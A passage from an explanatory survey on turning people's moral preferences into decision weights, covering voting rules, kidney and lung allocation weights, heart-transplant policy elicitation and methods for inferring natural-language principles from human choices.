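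The Borda count also has a weakness: removing options that could not have won can change the winner. Noothigattu and colleagues give an example in which half the voters rank five options x, u, v, y, w and the other half rank them y, w, x, u, v. Option x wins with 6 points to y's 5. If u and v become unavailable, y beats x by 3 points to 2, even though no voter has changed their mind. This can't happen with their summary model, because each option's utility doesn't depend on the other options.

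Case-by-case voting doesn't by itself protect minorities either, because the same 51 per cent of voters win every decision if they always agree. In *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making*, Chandak, Goel and Peters (2023) use voting rules that take earlier decisions into account, so that a group that keeps losing eventually wins some decisions. Under the strongest version of their guarantee, if a group makes up 30 per cent of voters and agrees in half of the rounds, at least one member must approve of about 15 per cent of all the decisions. The rule that meets this version needs all the votes in advance, which is impossible for car accidents. Another of their rules needs only the votes so far but gives a weaker guarantee.

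In a test on Moral Machine data, researchers fitted a model to each country and let the countries vote. When the countries' preferences weren't already very similar, this gave much fairer results across countries than a single model trained on the same number of answers from each.

The drawback of sharing out decisions is that similar cases get different treatment. Suppose 70 per cent of voters would save the passengers in a certain kind of accident and 30 per cent would save the pedestrians. If that accident happened repeatedly, a proportional rule would save the pedestrians about three times in ten. The rule is fair to the voters, but the families of pedestrians who died could reasonably ask why others in the same position lived.

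In *The End Justifies the Mean*, Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) avoid the problem by using the same set of weights in every case. They replace the ordinary average with the angular mean, which minimizes the sum of squared angles to each person's weights. With two groups, it lies 30 per cent of the way from the majority's arrow to that of a 30 per cent minority, so the minority wins 30 per cent of disputes in every row of the earlier table. They also prove that, when options vary equally in every direction, people who share the same weights will in the long run agree with the collective rule on a share of comparisons at least as large as their share of the population.

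The choice of method made almost no difference on the original Moral Machine and kidney data because the voters were too similar. The arrows of two voters were on average only 21 degrees apart in the Moral Machine data and 57 degrees apart in the kidney data. All five methods easily passed the proportionality test on the kidney data, which had 404 individual participants. But the scores imply that the participant who fared worst agreed with the collective ranking on only about a third of pairs, less than the half expected by chance.

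The test is easy to pass because it requires the rule to agree with one person in 404 on only 0.25 per cent of pairs. When Baharav and colleagues kept only the two kidney features that divided people most, the ordinary average failed even this test. The angular mean passed, but judging by its score, it agreed with the participant who fared worst on less than 1 per cent of pairs. A voting rule that reduces people's influence after they get their way raised that figure to about 19 per cent. The guarantee is useful for large groups with identical weights, but a 30 per cent minority whose members' weights differ slightly is not guaranteed agreement on 30 per cent of pairs.

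### Whose answers count

Every method combines the weights of whichever people it is given. Noothigattu and colleagues count each Moral Machine visitor once, so their average describes the mostly young and mostly male people who chose to visit the website. The size of the Moral Machine, which Agrawal and colleagues call the largest moral reasoning experiment ever conducted, reduces only random error. With 1.3 million randomly chosen people, a percentage would typically be off by about 0.04 percentage points, but self-selection can cause far larger errors.

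For example, suppose women give a feature an average weight of +0.4 and men give it −0.2. In a sample that is 70 per cent male, the average is −0.02. In a population with equal numbers of men and women, it is +0.10, which reverses the collective decision in every case where the feature determines the outcome. Reweighting the answers by sex would fix this example, as long as the women in the sample weigh the feature as other women do.

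Noothigattu and colleagues also worry that visitors were poorly informed or answered hastily, though they expect much of the resulting noise to cancel out. An alternative is to ask a smaller group of people who know the subject, as a food charity did with its donors, recipients, volunteers and staff. Feffer and colleagues cite an argument by Conitzer and colleagues that participation depends on local context, which crowdsourcing removes. They also cite a Swiss survey whose respondents' preferences about driverless cars differed from those of people elsewhere.

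They also recommend that people discuss their disagreements before or alongside a vote, citing research that this can lead to better outcomes than voting alone. Discussion might bring people's weights closer together, which would make the choice of aggregation method matter less. But in a panel small enough for a real discussion, each member also has enough influence to gain from exaggerating.

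## Priority weights for allocating organs and other scarce goods

The United States has ranked candidates for donated lungs by a weighted sum since 9 March 2023 (Jiang, Alderete and colleagues, 2026, *An early nationwide analysis on the continuous distribution of lung-involved multiorgan transplantation*). The weights draw partly on a survey of 196 people. Researchers have also used people's choices to break ties between kidney patients, distribute surplus food and design rules for heart transplants. These projects differ in who was asked, what they were asked about, and how much the weights affect the final decision.

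### Breaking ties in a kidney exchange

A kidney patient may have a friend or relative who is willing to donate but medically incompatible. In a kidney exchange, two such pairs swap donors. Three or four pairs can also form a cycle, but rarely more, because surgeons perform all the operations in a cycle at once so that no donor can back out after their own patient has received a kidney. A computer searches for the set of cycles with the highest total weight. According to Freedman and colleagues, a committee often sets these weights in an opaque and ad hoc way.

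They tried to get the weights from the public instead. They recruited 289 new people through the online platform Amazon Mechanical Turk and showed each of them all 28 pairs of the eight patient profiles from their earlier survey, asking every time which patient should get a single kidney. To turn the 8,092 answers into scores, they used the Bradley-Terry model:

P(i over j) = pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ)

This is the logistic choice rule in another form, with each score p equal to e raised to the patient's utility. Freedman and colleagues fitted it twice, once with a separate score for every profile and once with scores computed from three feature weights.

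| Profile | Chosen | Separate score | Score from three weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age 30, drank rarely, healthy | 94% | 1 | 1 |
| Age 30, drank rarely, past skin cancer | 77% | 0.236 | 0.291 |
| Age 30, drank heavily, healthy | 63% | 0.103 | 0.132 |
| Age 70, drank rarely, healthy | 56% | 0.070 | 0.089 |
| Age 30, drank heavily, past skin cancer | 44% | 0.036 | 0.038 |
| Age 70, drank rarely, past skin cancer | 36% | 0.024 | 0.026 |
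| Age 70, drank heavily, healthy | 24% | 0.011 | 0.012 |
| Age 70, drank heavily, past skin cancer | 6% | 0.003 | 0.003 |

The last column differs from the paper's table, where several scores seem to be in the wrong rows. In the order shown here, the scores multiply as the model requires, which they don't as printed in the paper, and they agree closely with the separate scores. The weights are the logarithms of these reordered scores. Being 30 instead of 70 adds 2.4 to a patient's utility, having drunk rarely adds 2.0, and having had no skin cancer adds 1.2.

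Freedman and colleagues' algorithm first finds the largest number of patients who can get a kidney, then picks the solution with the highest total score among those that reach this number. Suppose one patient has blood type A and a donor of type B, while two others have type B and donors of type A. Only one of those two can swap donors with the first patient. The standard algorithm chooses between them arbitrarily, and the new one chooses the patient with the higher score. Nobody in the survey had to choose between different numbers of patients, so Freedman and colleagues considered it inappropriate to use the scores for such decisions. The top patient's score is more than four times the second-highest, but they don't conclude that saving the top patient matters four times as much.

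The researchers tested the tie-breaking rule in 20 simulations of five years each, in which half of the planned matches fell through, as many do in practice. The old and new algorithms both matched about 62 per cent of pairs. All eight patient profiles had roughly the same chance of a match under the old algorithm. Although the new one used the rule only to break ties, it matched patients with the best profile almost twice as often as those with the worst.

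Nearly all of this effect fell on pairs that are hard to match because the patient has blood type O or the donor has type AB. Other pairs usually found a match anyway. The survey's penalty for heavy drinking would therefore reduce the chance of a match far more for a patient with type O than for one with type AB. None of the 289 respondents had considered this difference.

Freedman and colleagues got nearly the same matches when they replaced the scores with almost equal numbers in the same order (1, 0.999, 0.998 and so on). The two sets of scores can lead to different choices. Treating one patient with the best profile and one with the worst has a higher total than treating two with the second-best profile under the original scores (1.003 against 0.472), but a lower total under the replacements (1.993 against 1.998). Such conflicts were evidently too rare to affect the simulated results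 much. For breaking ties, then, a survey mostly needs to get the order of the profiles right, which is much easier than measuring trade-off rates.

Freedman and colleagues call the project a proof of concept and advise against using their weights in a real exchange. Weights for a real exchange would need to cover more than two ages and draw on expert advice about matters such as the prognosis after skin cancer, as well as input from patients, donors and hospital staff.

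### Models that vote on food donations

Min Kyung Lee and colleagues (2019) did involve the people affected. In *WeBuildAI*, they worked with a service that collects surplus food, which volunteers drive to organizations that need it. Sending a donation to the nearest organization saves the volunteer time, but a more distant one may serve poorer people. Keswani and colleagues describe this choice as a trade-off between equity and efficiency.

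Donors, volunteers, recipient organizations and the charity's employees each built a model of their own views. When a donation comes in, each model ranks the possible recipients, and the system combines the rankings with the Borda count, a voting rule that Kahng and colleagues found robust to errors in such models. In the following invented example with four models and three recipients, a first place gets two points and a second place gets one.

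| Model | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee | School | Pantry | Shelter |
| Volunteer | Pantry | School | Shelter |
| Recipient organization | Shelter | School | Pantry |
| Donor | Shelter | School | Pantry |

The school wins with five points, ahead of the shelter with four and the pantry with three. The shelter has the most first places, but every model ranks the school first or second.

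Lee and colleagues report that participants felt confident that the models represented their beliefs. They also found that the process made the algorithm's distribution of food fairer and exposed inconsistencies in employees' earlier decisions. Confidence is weaker evidence of a model's accuracy than successful predictions, and people may trust a model partly because they helped to build it. But unlike the kidney respondents, these participants knew the service and would be affected by the results.

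The method does not specify how many votes each group should have. In the example, a second volunteer with the same ranking would bring the pantry to five points and the school to six, and a third would tie them at seven.

### Weights from direct questions about importance

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which makes the rules for allocating organs in the United States, took another approach. Its old lung rules sorted candidates into classes with hard boundaries, such as inside or outside a circle around the donor's hospital. The new rules use a composite allocation score:

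score = Σ weight × rating

Each rating runs from 0 to 1 and measures one attribute of the candidate, such as how likely they are to die without a transplant. The United Network for Organ Sharing (UNOS), which helped develop the score, explains that the aim was to separate clinical decisions from ethical ones by using clinical data to set the ratings and value judgements to set the weights.

To find the weights, the network used the analytic hierarchy process (AHP), which the mathematician Thomas Saaty introduced in 1977. People don't choose between patients in an AHP exercise. They compare the attributes themselves and rate how much more important one is than another, from 1 (equally important) to 9 (extremely more important). Suppose someone considers urgency three times as important as survival after the transplant and six times as important as travel, and considers survival twice as important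 as travel. Their answers form a matrix:

| | Urgency | Survival | Travel |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Urgency** | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| **Survival** | 1/3 | 1 | 2 |
| **Travel** | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1 |

The first column adds up to 1.5. Dividing its entries by 1.5 gives weights of 0.67 for urgency, 0.22 for survival and 0.11 for travel. The answers are consistent (3 × 2 = 6), so the other two columns give the same weights.

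Real answers often aren't. If this person had called urgency only twice as important as travel, each column would give different weights. Saaty's solution is to look for a list of weights w that the matrix A only stretches, without changing the ratios between them:

A w = λ w

With the inconsistent answers, this gives weights of 0.55, 0.26 and 0.19. The number λ measures how inconsistent the answers are. For three attributes, it equals 3 if the answers are perfectly consistent, and here it is 3.14. Saaty divides the excess over 3 by the average excess for random answers. The ratio here is about 0.12, slightly above his usual limit of 0.1, so he would ask the person to reconsider.

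AHP takes only a few questions, but they are hard to interpret. "Is urgency more important than travel?" has no clear answer unless we know how much urgency and how many miles. The network's analysis of its old lung rules illustrates the problem. The research firm RTI International estimated the weights implicit in those rules from match runs, the ranked lists of candidates that a computer produces for each donor. *Continuous Distribution of Lungs Summer 2020 Prioritization Exercise* (Alcorn, 2020) reports a weight of 81 per cent for proximity to the donor's hospital. But this figure compares a candidate at the hospital with one 4,415 nautical miles away, further than lungs can realistically travel. If points fell evenly with distance, a difference of 500 miles would be worth about 9 points, and proximity would make up about a third of the total instead of four-fifths, even though the rules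 are the same.

### Who answered, and how much it mattered

From August to the start of October 2020, anyone could take part in the lung exercise, and 196 people did, taking eight minutes on average. According to minutes from OPTN (2020), 44 per cent worked at transplant hospitals, 31 per cent were patients, 9 per cent worked for the organizations that recover organs from donors, and 5 per cent were members of the public or others. Of the 57 patients in this breakdown, only about ten (17 per cent) were waiting for a transplant or related to someone who was. Many of the patients lived around Washington, D.C., because a committee member from the area had encouraged them to join.

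Staff told the committee that informed participation mattered more than a large sample, and Alcorn stresses that the exercise was not an opinion poll. His main comparison gives six groups equal weight, so about eight specialists in tissue compatibility had as much influence as about 86 hospital professionals.

The table compares the community's weights with the score that came into use in 2023 and with the weights of the network's lung committee, which did the exercise before and after seeing the community's answers. The committee's later weights come from a presentation by OPTN (2021).

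| Attribute | Old rules | Community | Committee, before | Committee, after | 2023 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 7% | 18% | 27% | 29% | 25% |
| Survival after transplant | 3% | 19% | 10% | 13% | 25% |
| Biology (hard to match) | 5% | 18% | 19% | 17% | 15% |
| Under 18 | 4% | 22% | 26% | 31% | 20% |
| Prior living donor | – | 11% | 9% | 4% | 5% |
| Placement efficiency | 81% | 10% | 9% | 6% | 10% |

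Alcorn lists biology at 10 per cent in the committee's first answers, but 19 per cent would make the column add up to 100 and fit the total he gives elsewhere for equity-related attributes.

Before the committee repeated the exercise, staff asked its members to read the community's comments and be ready to argue for views they didn't share. The members then moved further from the community overall, and the sum of the differences across all six rows grew from 26 to 38 percentage points. In the minutes of another meeting, OPTN (2020) realistically describes the AHP results as something that "can help inform" the weights.

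The 2023 score is closer to the community's answers, with a gap of 24 points. It also gives urgency and survival equal weight, as the community nearly did, whereas the committee had put more than twice as much weight on urgency as on survival. The 196 participants may not have caused the change, because the committee had asked for simulations of several sets of weights, including one with urgency and survival equal, and the public could comment again on the full proposal before it became policy.

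Participants may have had more influence on how "survival" was defined. The exercise asked about surviving the first year after a transplant. Several people commented that one year was too short, and one wrote that their vote would be different for longer-term outcomes. The current score considers five-year survival, according to OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* (2026). This probably suits those participants better, but the exercise didn't measure how much weight people give to five-year survival.

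In simulations by Valapour and colleagues, composite scores reduced deaths on the waiting list by 36 to 47 per cent. The review *Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation* (2026) reports that early studies of real patients have also found more transplants and fewer deaths among people waiting. These results support the new system as a whole, but they can't show that its weights are the right ones, since a different set might have saved as many lives and distributed the organs differently.

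### The lung weights change

The 2023 weights lasted about three years. In October 2025, a preliminary analysis by the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the federal agency that oversees the network, found a correlation between the new lung score and a rise in allocation out of sequence, in which candidates are skipped and the organ goes to someone lower on the list. The network's board responded with an emergency change. HRSA's *Changes to the Lung Composite Allocation Score (CAS) Now in Effect* explains that the change raised the weight on placement efficiency from 10 to 15 per cent and cut the other weights proportionally, to shorten the distance that lungs travel.

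The five-point increase, together with the cuts to the other weights, makes placement efficiency count for 59 per cent more than before relative to every other attribute. Suppose two candidates differ only in urgency and location, with the following invented ratings.

| | Urgency rating | Placement rating | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sicker, further away | 0.6 | 0.4 | 19.0 | 20.2 |
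| Less sick, nearer | 0.4 | 0.8 | 18.0 | 21.4 |

The sicker candidate used to rank first and now ranks second. In practice, the effect also depends on a new formula for converting distance into a rating, which the board introduced at the same time.

The board voted in November 2025. In a February letter to HRSA and the network, supported by 17 other patient groups, Lung Transplant Foundation (2026) said the board had done so despite the lung committee's unanimous opposition. The foundation says modelling discussed by the committee shows that more candidates will die waiting, especially those who are hard to match because of their blood type or short stature. It also argues that the problem of skipped candidates "has largely resolved itself" for lungs. The foundation represents lung patients and isn't neutral, but the network's rationale rests on preliminary evidence too.

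In its summary of the board's February meeting, OPTN (2026) promised public comment within six months. According to people who commented on the OPTN proposal in June, the change took effect on 7 May 2026. The comment period has since closed, according to the Lung Transplant Foundation's campaign page *Protect the Future of Lung Transplantation* (2026), and the new weights apply while the proposal goes through the formal process.

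Work on other organs is less advanced. *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys Winter 2022 Prioritization Exercise* (Larkin, 2022) reports a similar exercise that the network ran for kidneys. OPTN's *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys and Pancreata Update* describes work on attributes, ratings and a first request for simulations, but not a finished policy. Heart candidates still have one of six statuses, based mainly on urgency. In October 2026 a group of computer scientists and surgeons described composite scores as in use for lungs and still under consideration for hearts.

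### Asking about outcomes instead of patients

That description comes from Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*. They argue that the lung and kidney projects were wrong to ask people which patient should come first, because that question mixes up ends and means. The ends are what people want from the system, such as fewer deaths. A priority rule is a means to those ends, and ordinary respondents can't know what it will lead to. For example, someone who always favours the sickest patient may want to save as many lives as possible, but the sickest patients may live only a short time after the operation.

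The dispute over lungs fits this argument. The board raised the weight on short journeys to change how staff place organs, and HRSA did not claim that short journeys had become more valuable in themselves. The weight is therefore partly a prediction about behaviour, which a survey about values can't test.

Zilberstein and colleagues therefore asked people to compare whole policies by their results. Each question showed two policies with six outcomes, such as the average number of life-years gained per donated heart and the share of people who survive a year on the waiting list. A participant might have to choose between 0.7 more life-years per heart and a transplant rate 5.5 percentage points higher for people from poor communities. Participants could also answer that the policies were too close to call.

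The researchers assume that each person's utility is a weighted sum of the six outcomes, with positive weights that add up to 1. They choose each question based on the earlier answers. With only two outcomes, if the weight on life-years could be anything between 0 and 1, the best first question is one that a person with a weight of 0.5 would find balanced, because any answer except a tie rules out half of the possibilities. The next question tests 0.25 or 0.75. Five questions narrow the weight to a range about 0.03 wide.

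Six outcomes require a more elaborate version:

1. The algorithm keeps track of all the sets of weights that fit the answers so far, and asks questions that cut through the middle of this region. It does so for up to 30 questions.
2. If the region is still too large, the algorithm turns to a list of millions of candidate weightings. It draws a small sample and has the person rank it through further comparisons.
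3. From this ranking it works out which other candidates can't be the best match, and deletes them without asking about them.
4. It repeats the second and third steps until few candidates remain, then finds the best one by direct comparison.

If people answer without error, the estimated weights are guaranteed to lie within a chosen distance of their true weights. Because people make mistakes, the researchers also simulated respondents with noisy answers. Their algorithm had about 30 per cent less error than another algorithm that needs a similar number of questions.

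The researchers shared the survey with academic communities. Twenty-six people finished, after about 40 questions on average, and another 22 gave up after about eight. More than half of those who finished had a doctorate, and most were under 36. The researchers then asked each of them ten more questions, chosen at random. The fitted weights predicted 75.8 per cent of the answers exactly, and language models that also read participants' explanations did no better. The figure rises to 91.2 per cent if wrong predictions count as correct when the model put the two policies no more than 0.1 apart. Most of the errors were therefore probably close calls, but the higher figure is not a better estimate of accuracy.

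### What the optimized heart policy achieved

The researchers averaged the 26 sets of weights and trained a neural network to choose recipients so as to maximize the resulting utility. They tested it on records of patients and donors from April to December 2019. The table compares the network with the current rules and with a plan computed in hindsight using data on every donor and patient.

| Outcome | Mean weight | Current rules | Optimized policy | Hindsight |
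|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life-years gained per heart | 0.37 | 4.53 | 10.10 | 10.06 |
| One-year survival without a transplant | 0.28 | 87.3% | 87.4% | 87.6% |
| Transplant within a year | 0.12 | 45.4% | 47.5% | 50.3% |
| Transplant rate, hard-to-match patients | 0.10 | 58.5% | 59.5% | 60.0% |
| Transplant rate, poor communities | 0.09 | 58.8% | 66.2% | 67.3% |
| Miles travelled per heart | 0.04 | 610 | 731 | 322 |
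| **Utility** | | **0.308** | **0.441** | **0.466** |
| **Share of the hindsight utility** | | **0.66** | **0.95** | **1.00** |

The optimized policy reaches 0.95 of the best achievable utility, compared with 0.66 for the current rules. It does better on five outcomes and worse on travel, which rises by 20 per cent. Participants gave travel little weight, so longer journeys barely lower the policy's utility. On the researchers' scales, one extra life-year per heart offsets roughly 540 extra miles. But the model weights every mile equally. Surgeons have less than four hours before a donated heart deteriorates too much, so the last hundred miles of a long flight matter far more than the first.

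The comparison also favors the new policy, because it measures performance by the same utility that the new policy was trained to maximize, while the current rules were written for other purposes. A high score shows that the optimization works, but it is not evidence about whether the 26 participants' weights are the right ones.

The ratios also depend on an arbitrary starting point. Adding the same amount to every policy's utility would not change any participant's answers, but it would change the ratios. If the scale for survival on the waiting list started at 0 per cent instead of 50, with each percentage point worth as much as before, the current rules would score about 0.79 instead of 0.66. Measuring how much of the gap between the current rules and the hindsight plan a policy closes avoids this problem. The optimized policy closes 84 per cent of the gap. A policy that always picks the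 patient with the most predicted life-years to gain closes 77 per cent, without using anyone's weights.

About nine-tenths of the improvement over the current rules comes from life-years, which are predicted by a statistical model rather than observed. Both new policies also use such predictions to choose patients. If the model overestimates how much certain patients would gain, the policies will tend to select those patients and be credited with life-years that never occur. Survival on the waiting list had the second-largest weight but hardly differed between policies, so it had almost no effect on the comparison.

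Asking about outcomes also hides things that some people care about. Participants never learned which patients a policy would pass over. Younger patients usually have more life-years to gain, so a policy that maximizes life-years may favour them, yet none of the questions mentioned age. Someone who thinks ranking patients by age is wrong in itself would want to know this, however good the total outcomes are. Because questions about outcomes and questions about patients each miss something, a careful project would use both and investigate cases where the answers conflict.

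### Stakeholders, law and clinical judgement

The four projects surveyed online workers, people connected with a charity, members of the transplant community and academics. None of these groups represents everyone with a stake in the result. People waiting for an organ have the most to lose, but each benefits from rules that favour patients like them. The wider public supplies the donors and has a less direct interest, but most people know little about transplants.

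Expertise is a better reason to consult someone about facts than to give their values extra weight. Freedman and colleagues observe that medical training doesn't seem especially helpful for judging how much it should matter that a patient has small children. But people's answers mix facts with values. In the lung exercise, staff of organ recovery organizations put more weight on placement efficiency than any other group did. If they did so because they expected trouble placing lungs over long distances, they were giving the committee a forecast, which should not have been averaged with other people's values. They also ranked prior living donors first, which network staff thought might reflect their experience with kidneys. Written reasons can help separate forecasts from values, but participants didn't have to give any.

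The law limits which weights the lung score can use. The score had to follow the National Organ Transplant Act and a federal regulation known as the Final Rule, whose goals include better access to transplants, fewer futile operations and a smaller role for geography. Survey results can't make it legal to ignore these goals. But the law doesn't set exact weights, and Alcorn notes that it doesn't require an even balance between equity and utility. Elicited weights are most useful for helping officials choose among the many weights the law permits.

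Clinical research can change who gets an organ without changing how much weight each moral consideration receives. HealthDay's *U.S. Candidate Risk Score Prioritizes Sicker Heart Transplant Candidates* (2026) describes a study by Grace Lyden and colleagues, who developed a new measure of urgency from five laboratory values and four kinds of device that support the heart. Among candidates waiting on the same day, the new measure was better than the current six statuses at identifying who was more likely to die soon (0.81 against 0.69, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Across 45,530 donated hearts, the candidate ranked first by the new measure would have had a 15.7 per cent risk of dying within six weeks without a transplant, compared with 11.2 per cent under the current statuses. Someone who wants the sickest patients to come first should welcome the new measure, which no survey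 about values could have produced. Deciding how much urgency should count against survival after a transplant still requires a value judgement.

Doctors also need a way to depart from the score when it describes a patient badly. A policy brief from OPTN explains that lung programmes can request exceptions for individual candidates. But too many departures would make the published weights meaningless, which is why HRSA was worried about skipped candidates. If staff regularly pass over the top of the list because the offers are impractical, the weights they actually use differ from the official ones.

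Published weights make such disputes easier to have. The patient groups could object to a specific increase from 10 to 15 per cent, and the committee could ask for simulations of its effects. A heart patient passed over by a neural network would find it harder to learn which consideration was decisive, even if every weight in the network's objective came from a survey.

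## Principles in natural language as an alternative to weights

The people interviewed about kidney patients explained their choices in sentences rather than numbers. Language models can produce similar sentences from recorded choices. Each sentence is a principle, an ordinary-language description of what counts for or against an option, and a short list of principles can replace a list of weights. A patient or committee member can read the list and object to a particular principle without knowing statistics.

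The idea reverses Constitutional AI, a training method that the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2022. There, people write a list of principles, known as a constitution, and a language model uses it to judge answers. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, start from the judgements and search for a constitution that would reproduce them:

c* = argmax agreement(p, p_M(c)), with at most n principles in c

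Here p stands for the original choices and p_M(c) for the choices a language model M makes with constitution c in its instructions. Agreement is the share of choices that match.

### Finding the principles

Nobody can try every possible list of sentences, so Findeis and colleagues use a shortcut with five steps:

1. A language model sees one comparison at a time, along with the option the person chose, and proposes several principles that could explain the choice.
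2. A program converts each principle into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups principles with similar embeddings.
3. The program keeps one principle from each group, picked at random, and drops the rest as duplicates.
4. A language model applies each remaining principle separately to every comparison. It records a vote for the first option, a vote for the second, or "not relevant".
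5. The program drops principles that don't help to reproduce the choices or that are relevant to less than 10 per cent of comparisons. It ranks the others by correct votes minus incorrect votes and keeps the top few.

To judge a new pair of options, a language model reads them with the finished list of principles and picks one option. The model is the executor here, a term for whatever applies the principles to a case and returns a decision.

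Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, define two measures of a principle's quality. Coverage is the share of comparisons to which the principle applies, and accuracy is the share of those comparisons in which it favours the option the person chose. With N comparisons, the ranking in the fifth step depends on both:

correct − incorrect = N × coverage × (2 × accuracy − 1)

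In 1,000 comparisons, a broad principle that covers 80 per cent of them and is right 60 per cent of the time when it applies scores 160, the same as a narrow principle that covers 16 per cent and is always right.

A principle that applies to very few comparisons can have high accuracy by chance. In one of Clifford and colleagues' tests, the median principle on the list applied to about two of the 520 comparisons used to find the principles, and the median accuracy was 100 per cent. On new comparisons, average accuracy fell from 88 to 59 per cent. The 10 per cent cut-off would have removed many of these principles, but Clifford and colleagues had instead selected the list by how well its principles predicted choices together. *Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment* (2025) also found principles that fitted only the comparison they came from, and warned that such a principle may represent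 its whole group. To address this, the paper keeps the principle closest to the centre of each group instead of a random one.

A language model often agrees with people without a constitution, so even a constitution that predicts well may contribute little. Findeis and colleagues therefore reversed all the human choices in a dataset, so that the worse answer counted as the preferred one. GPT-4o matched 27 per cent of the reversed choices without a constitution, and 66 per cent of new reversed choices when given one inferred from 65 comparisons. The principles clearly conveyed something about the data, but on the original choices a constitution brought no improvement.

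The principles may still not be the reasons people had. In two datasets, a principle favouring "overly lengthy" answers predicted about 57 per cent of the choices it applied to. Probably few people wanted excessive length. They may have wanted more information, which longer answers tend to contain. Findeis and colleagues acknowledge that their method finds correlations and that several constitutions may fit the same choices equally well.

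### Three kidney choices and a fourth

The following invented example applies the method to a moral question. A respondent has decided the first three cases but not the fourth.

| Case | Patient A | Patient B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 dependents, waited 3 years | No dependents, waited 3 years | A |
| 2 | No dependents, waited 7 years | No dependents, waited 2 years | A |
| 3 | 1 dependent, waited 6 years | No dependents, waited 4 years | A |
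| 4 | 1 dependent, waited 2 years | No dependents, waited 8 years | ? |

A language model could reasonably propose two principles:

- Favour the patient with more dependents.
- Favour the patient who has waited longer.

Each principle applies to two of the first three cases and gives the right answer both times, so both have a coverage of 67 per cent and an accuracy of 100 per cent. In the fourth case, the first principle favours A and the second favours B. Counting votes produces a tie, and accuracy can't break it because the two principles are equally accurate. A language model would still give an answer, but its choice between the principles would have to come from its training or from the wording and order of the list.

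In a weighted sum, patient A gets the kidney if one dependent is worth more than six years of waiting:

weight per dependent > 6 × weight per year

The first three choices don't settle this either, since any two positive weights fit them. But the inequality shows that the missing number is a trade-off rate, and the respondent's answer to case 4 would limit its possible values. A hierarchical model could also estimate the rate from other people's answers, and an analyst could inspect that estimate.

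**A list of principles doesn't specify trade-off rates, so the executor has to supply them.** More data doesn't necessarily fix this. If the respondent chose B in case 4, a language model might revise the first principle to "favour the patient with more dependents, unless the other has waited much longer". The executor would then have to decide whether four years is "much longer".

Simple executors supply the rates in ways that are easy to see. A majority vote is a weighted sum in which every principle has the same weight and the size of a difference doesn't matter, so one extra year of waiting counts as much as ten. A priority vote follows the most accurate principle that applies, so it has a strict order of priorities, like the artificial participant in the kidney study.

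### The same principles with different executors

Clifford and colleagues measured how much the executor matters. They used three datasets of choices between chatbot answers rather than choices in moral dilemmas. AlpacaEval covers answers to instructions, Chatbot Arena comes from a website where visitors compare language models, and PRISM includes conversations about values and controversial topics. For each pairing of a dataset with one of six language models, they selected up to 30 principles. Several executors then applied the same principles to held-out comparisons.

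A refined version of the method drops weak principles early and rewrites mediocre ones after showing a language model where they succeed and fail. The original method produced principles such as "Select the response that includes more specific hashtags." Many of the refined principles contain exceptions, which settle some conflicts within the text of the principle itself. For example, an answer should give concrete details unless the user asked for brevity.

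| Executor | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, refined | Agreement with language model, original | Agreement with language model, refined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 64.5% | 65.5% | – | – |
| Majority vote | 60.7% | 64.6% | 73.4% | 78.4% |
| Priority vote | 60.1% | 62.5% | 71.0% | 75.2% |
| Many decision trees combined | 61.3% | 64.6% | 72.8% | 76.5% |
| One decision tree | 58.0% | 62.3% | 67.3% | 74.8% |

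With the original principles, the language model and the majority vote gave different answers in about 27 per cent of comparisons. The gap in accuracy explains little of this, because they could have agreed up to 96 per cent of the time with the same accuracies. Whenever they disagree, exactly one of them matches the human choice. Based on the table, the language model matched it in about 57 per cent of the disputed cases and the majority vote in 43 per cent. With the refined principles, the split was 52 to 48.

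Two executors can therefore be almost equally accurate and still treat more than a fifth of cases differently. If the cases were decisions about allocating kidneys, the choice of executor would determine who received many of them, even though the published principles were the same. Clifford and colleagues conclude that researchers should evaluate a constitution together with its executor.

A single decision tree does poorly because it checks one principle at a time. It can easily represent a strict order of priorities, but counting votes takes many more branches. For 29 principles that always apply, an exact majority vote needs a tree with at least 2¹⁴ (16,384) endpoints, while a strict order needs at most 59. Small trees therefore tend to behave like priority votes, and with the refined principles the two agreed 95.5 per cent of the time.

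Language models also differ in how they interpret the same principle. When two models both considered one of the original principles relevant, they agreed on which answer it favoured only 72.2 per cent of the time. A single model asked twice agreed with itself 80.5 per cent of the time, so random variation accounts for much, but not all, of the disagreement. Refining the principles raised agreement between models only to 73.0 per cent.

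Different models can also produce different principles from the same choices. A list from a DeepSeek model emphasized relationships and understanding the user's concerns, while one from GPT-4o-mini included practical advice about cash flow and maintenance. Their accuracy on new comparisons was nearly identical, at 65.7 and 66.0 per cent, so neither list can be treated as the only explanation of people's choices.

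Dilemmas might give different results. Two models would rarely disagree about which patient has waited longer, so votes on concrete principles should be more consistent than votes on whether an answer is clear. But every dilemma has considerations on both sides, so principles would often conflict, and the executor might matter even more.

### Learning from reasons as well as choices

The language model that proposes principles has to guess why someone made a choice. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel et al., 2026) gives the example of a user who wrote "I have a flurk in my glooben!" to a chatbot. Two possible answers were both polite requests for clarification, and the annotator preferred the longer one. The annotator's written reasons concerned tone, because the shorter answer included a request to rephrase the message in English, which seemed dismissive. From the choice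 alone, one might instead infer that people like detail.

Their method, Grounded Constitutional AI, gives the language model such reasons. It also uses statements about how AI should behave, which PRISM participants wrote separately from judging any answers. These statements matter because choices can't reveal a principle that both options satisfy, just as the first Moral Machine example couldn't reveal the weight per person. If chatbots almost never insult users, annotators rarely get the chance to reject an insulting answer, even if they strongly object to insults.

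The method has four steps:

1. A language model rewrites each reason or statement as one or more general principles.
2. A program groups similar principles. For the statements about values, it uses a method designed to keep different groups' views represented.
3. A language model summarizes the five most central principles in each group as one.
4. The program scores the summaries and keeps the best five from each source.

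Principles from reasons get a score for predicting choices:

score = correct votes / (relevant comparisons + 9)

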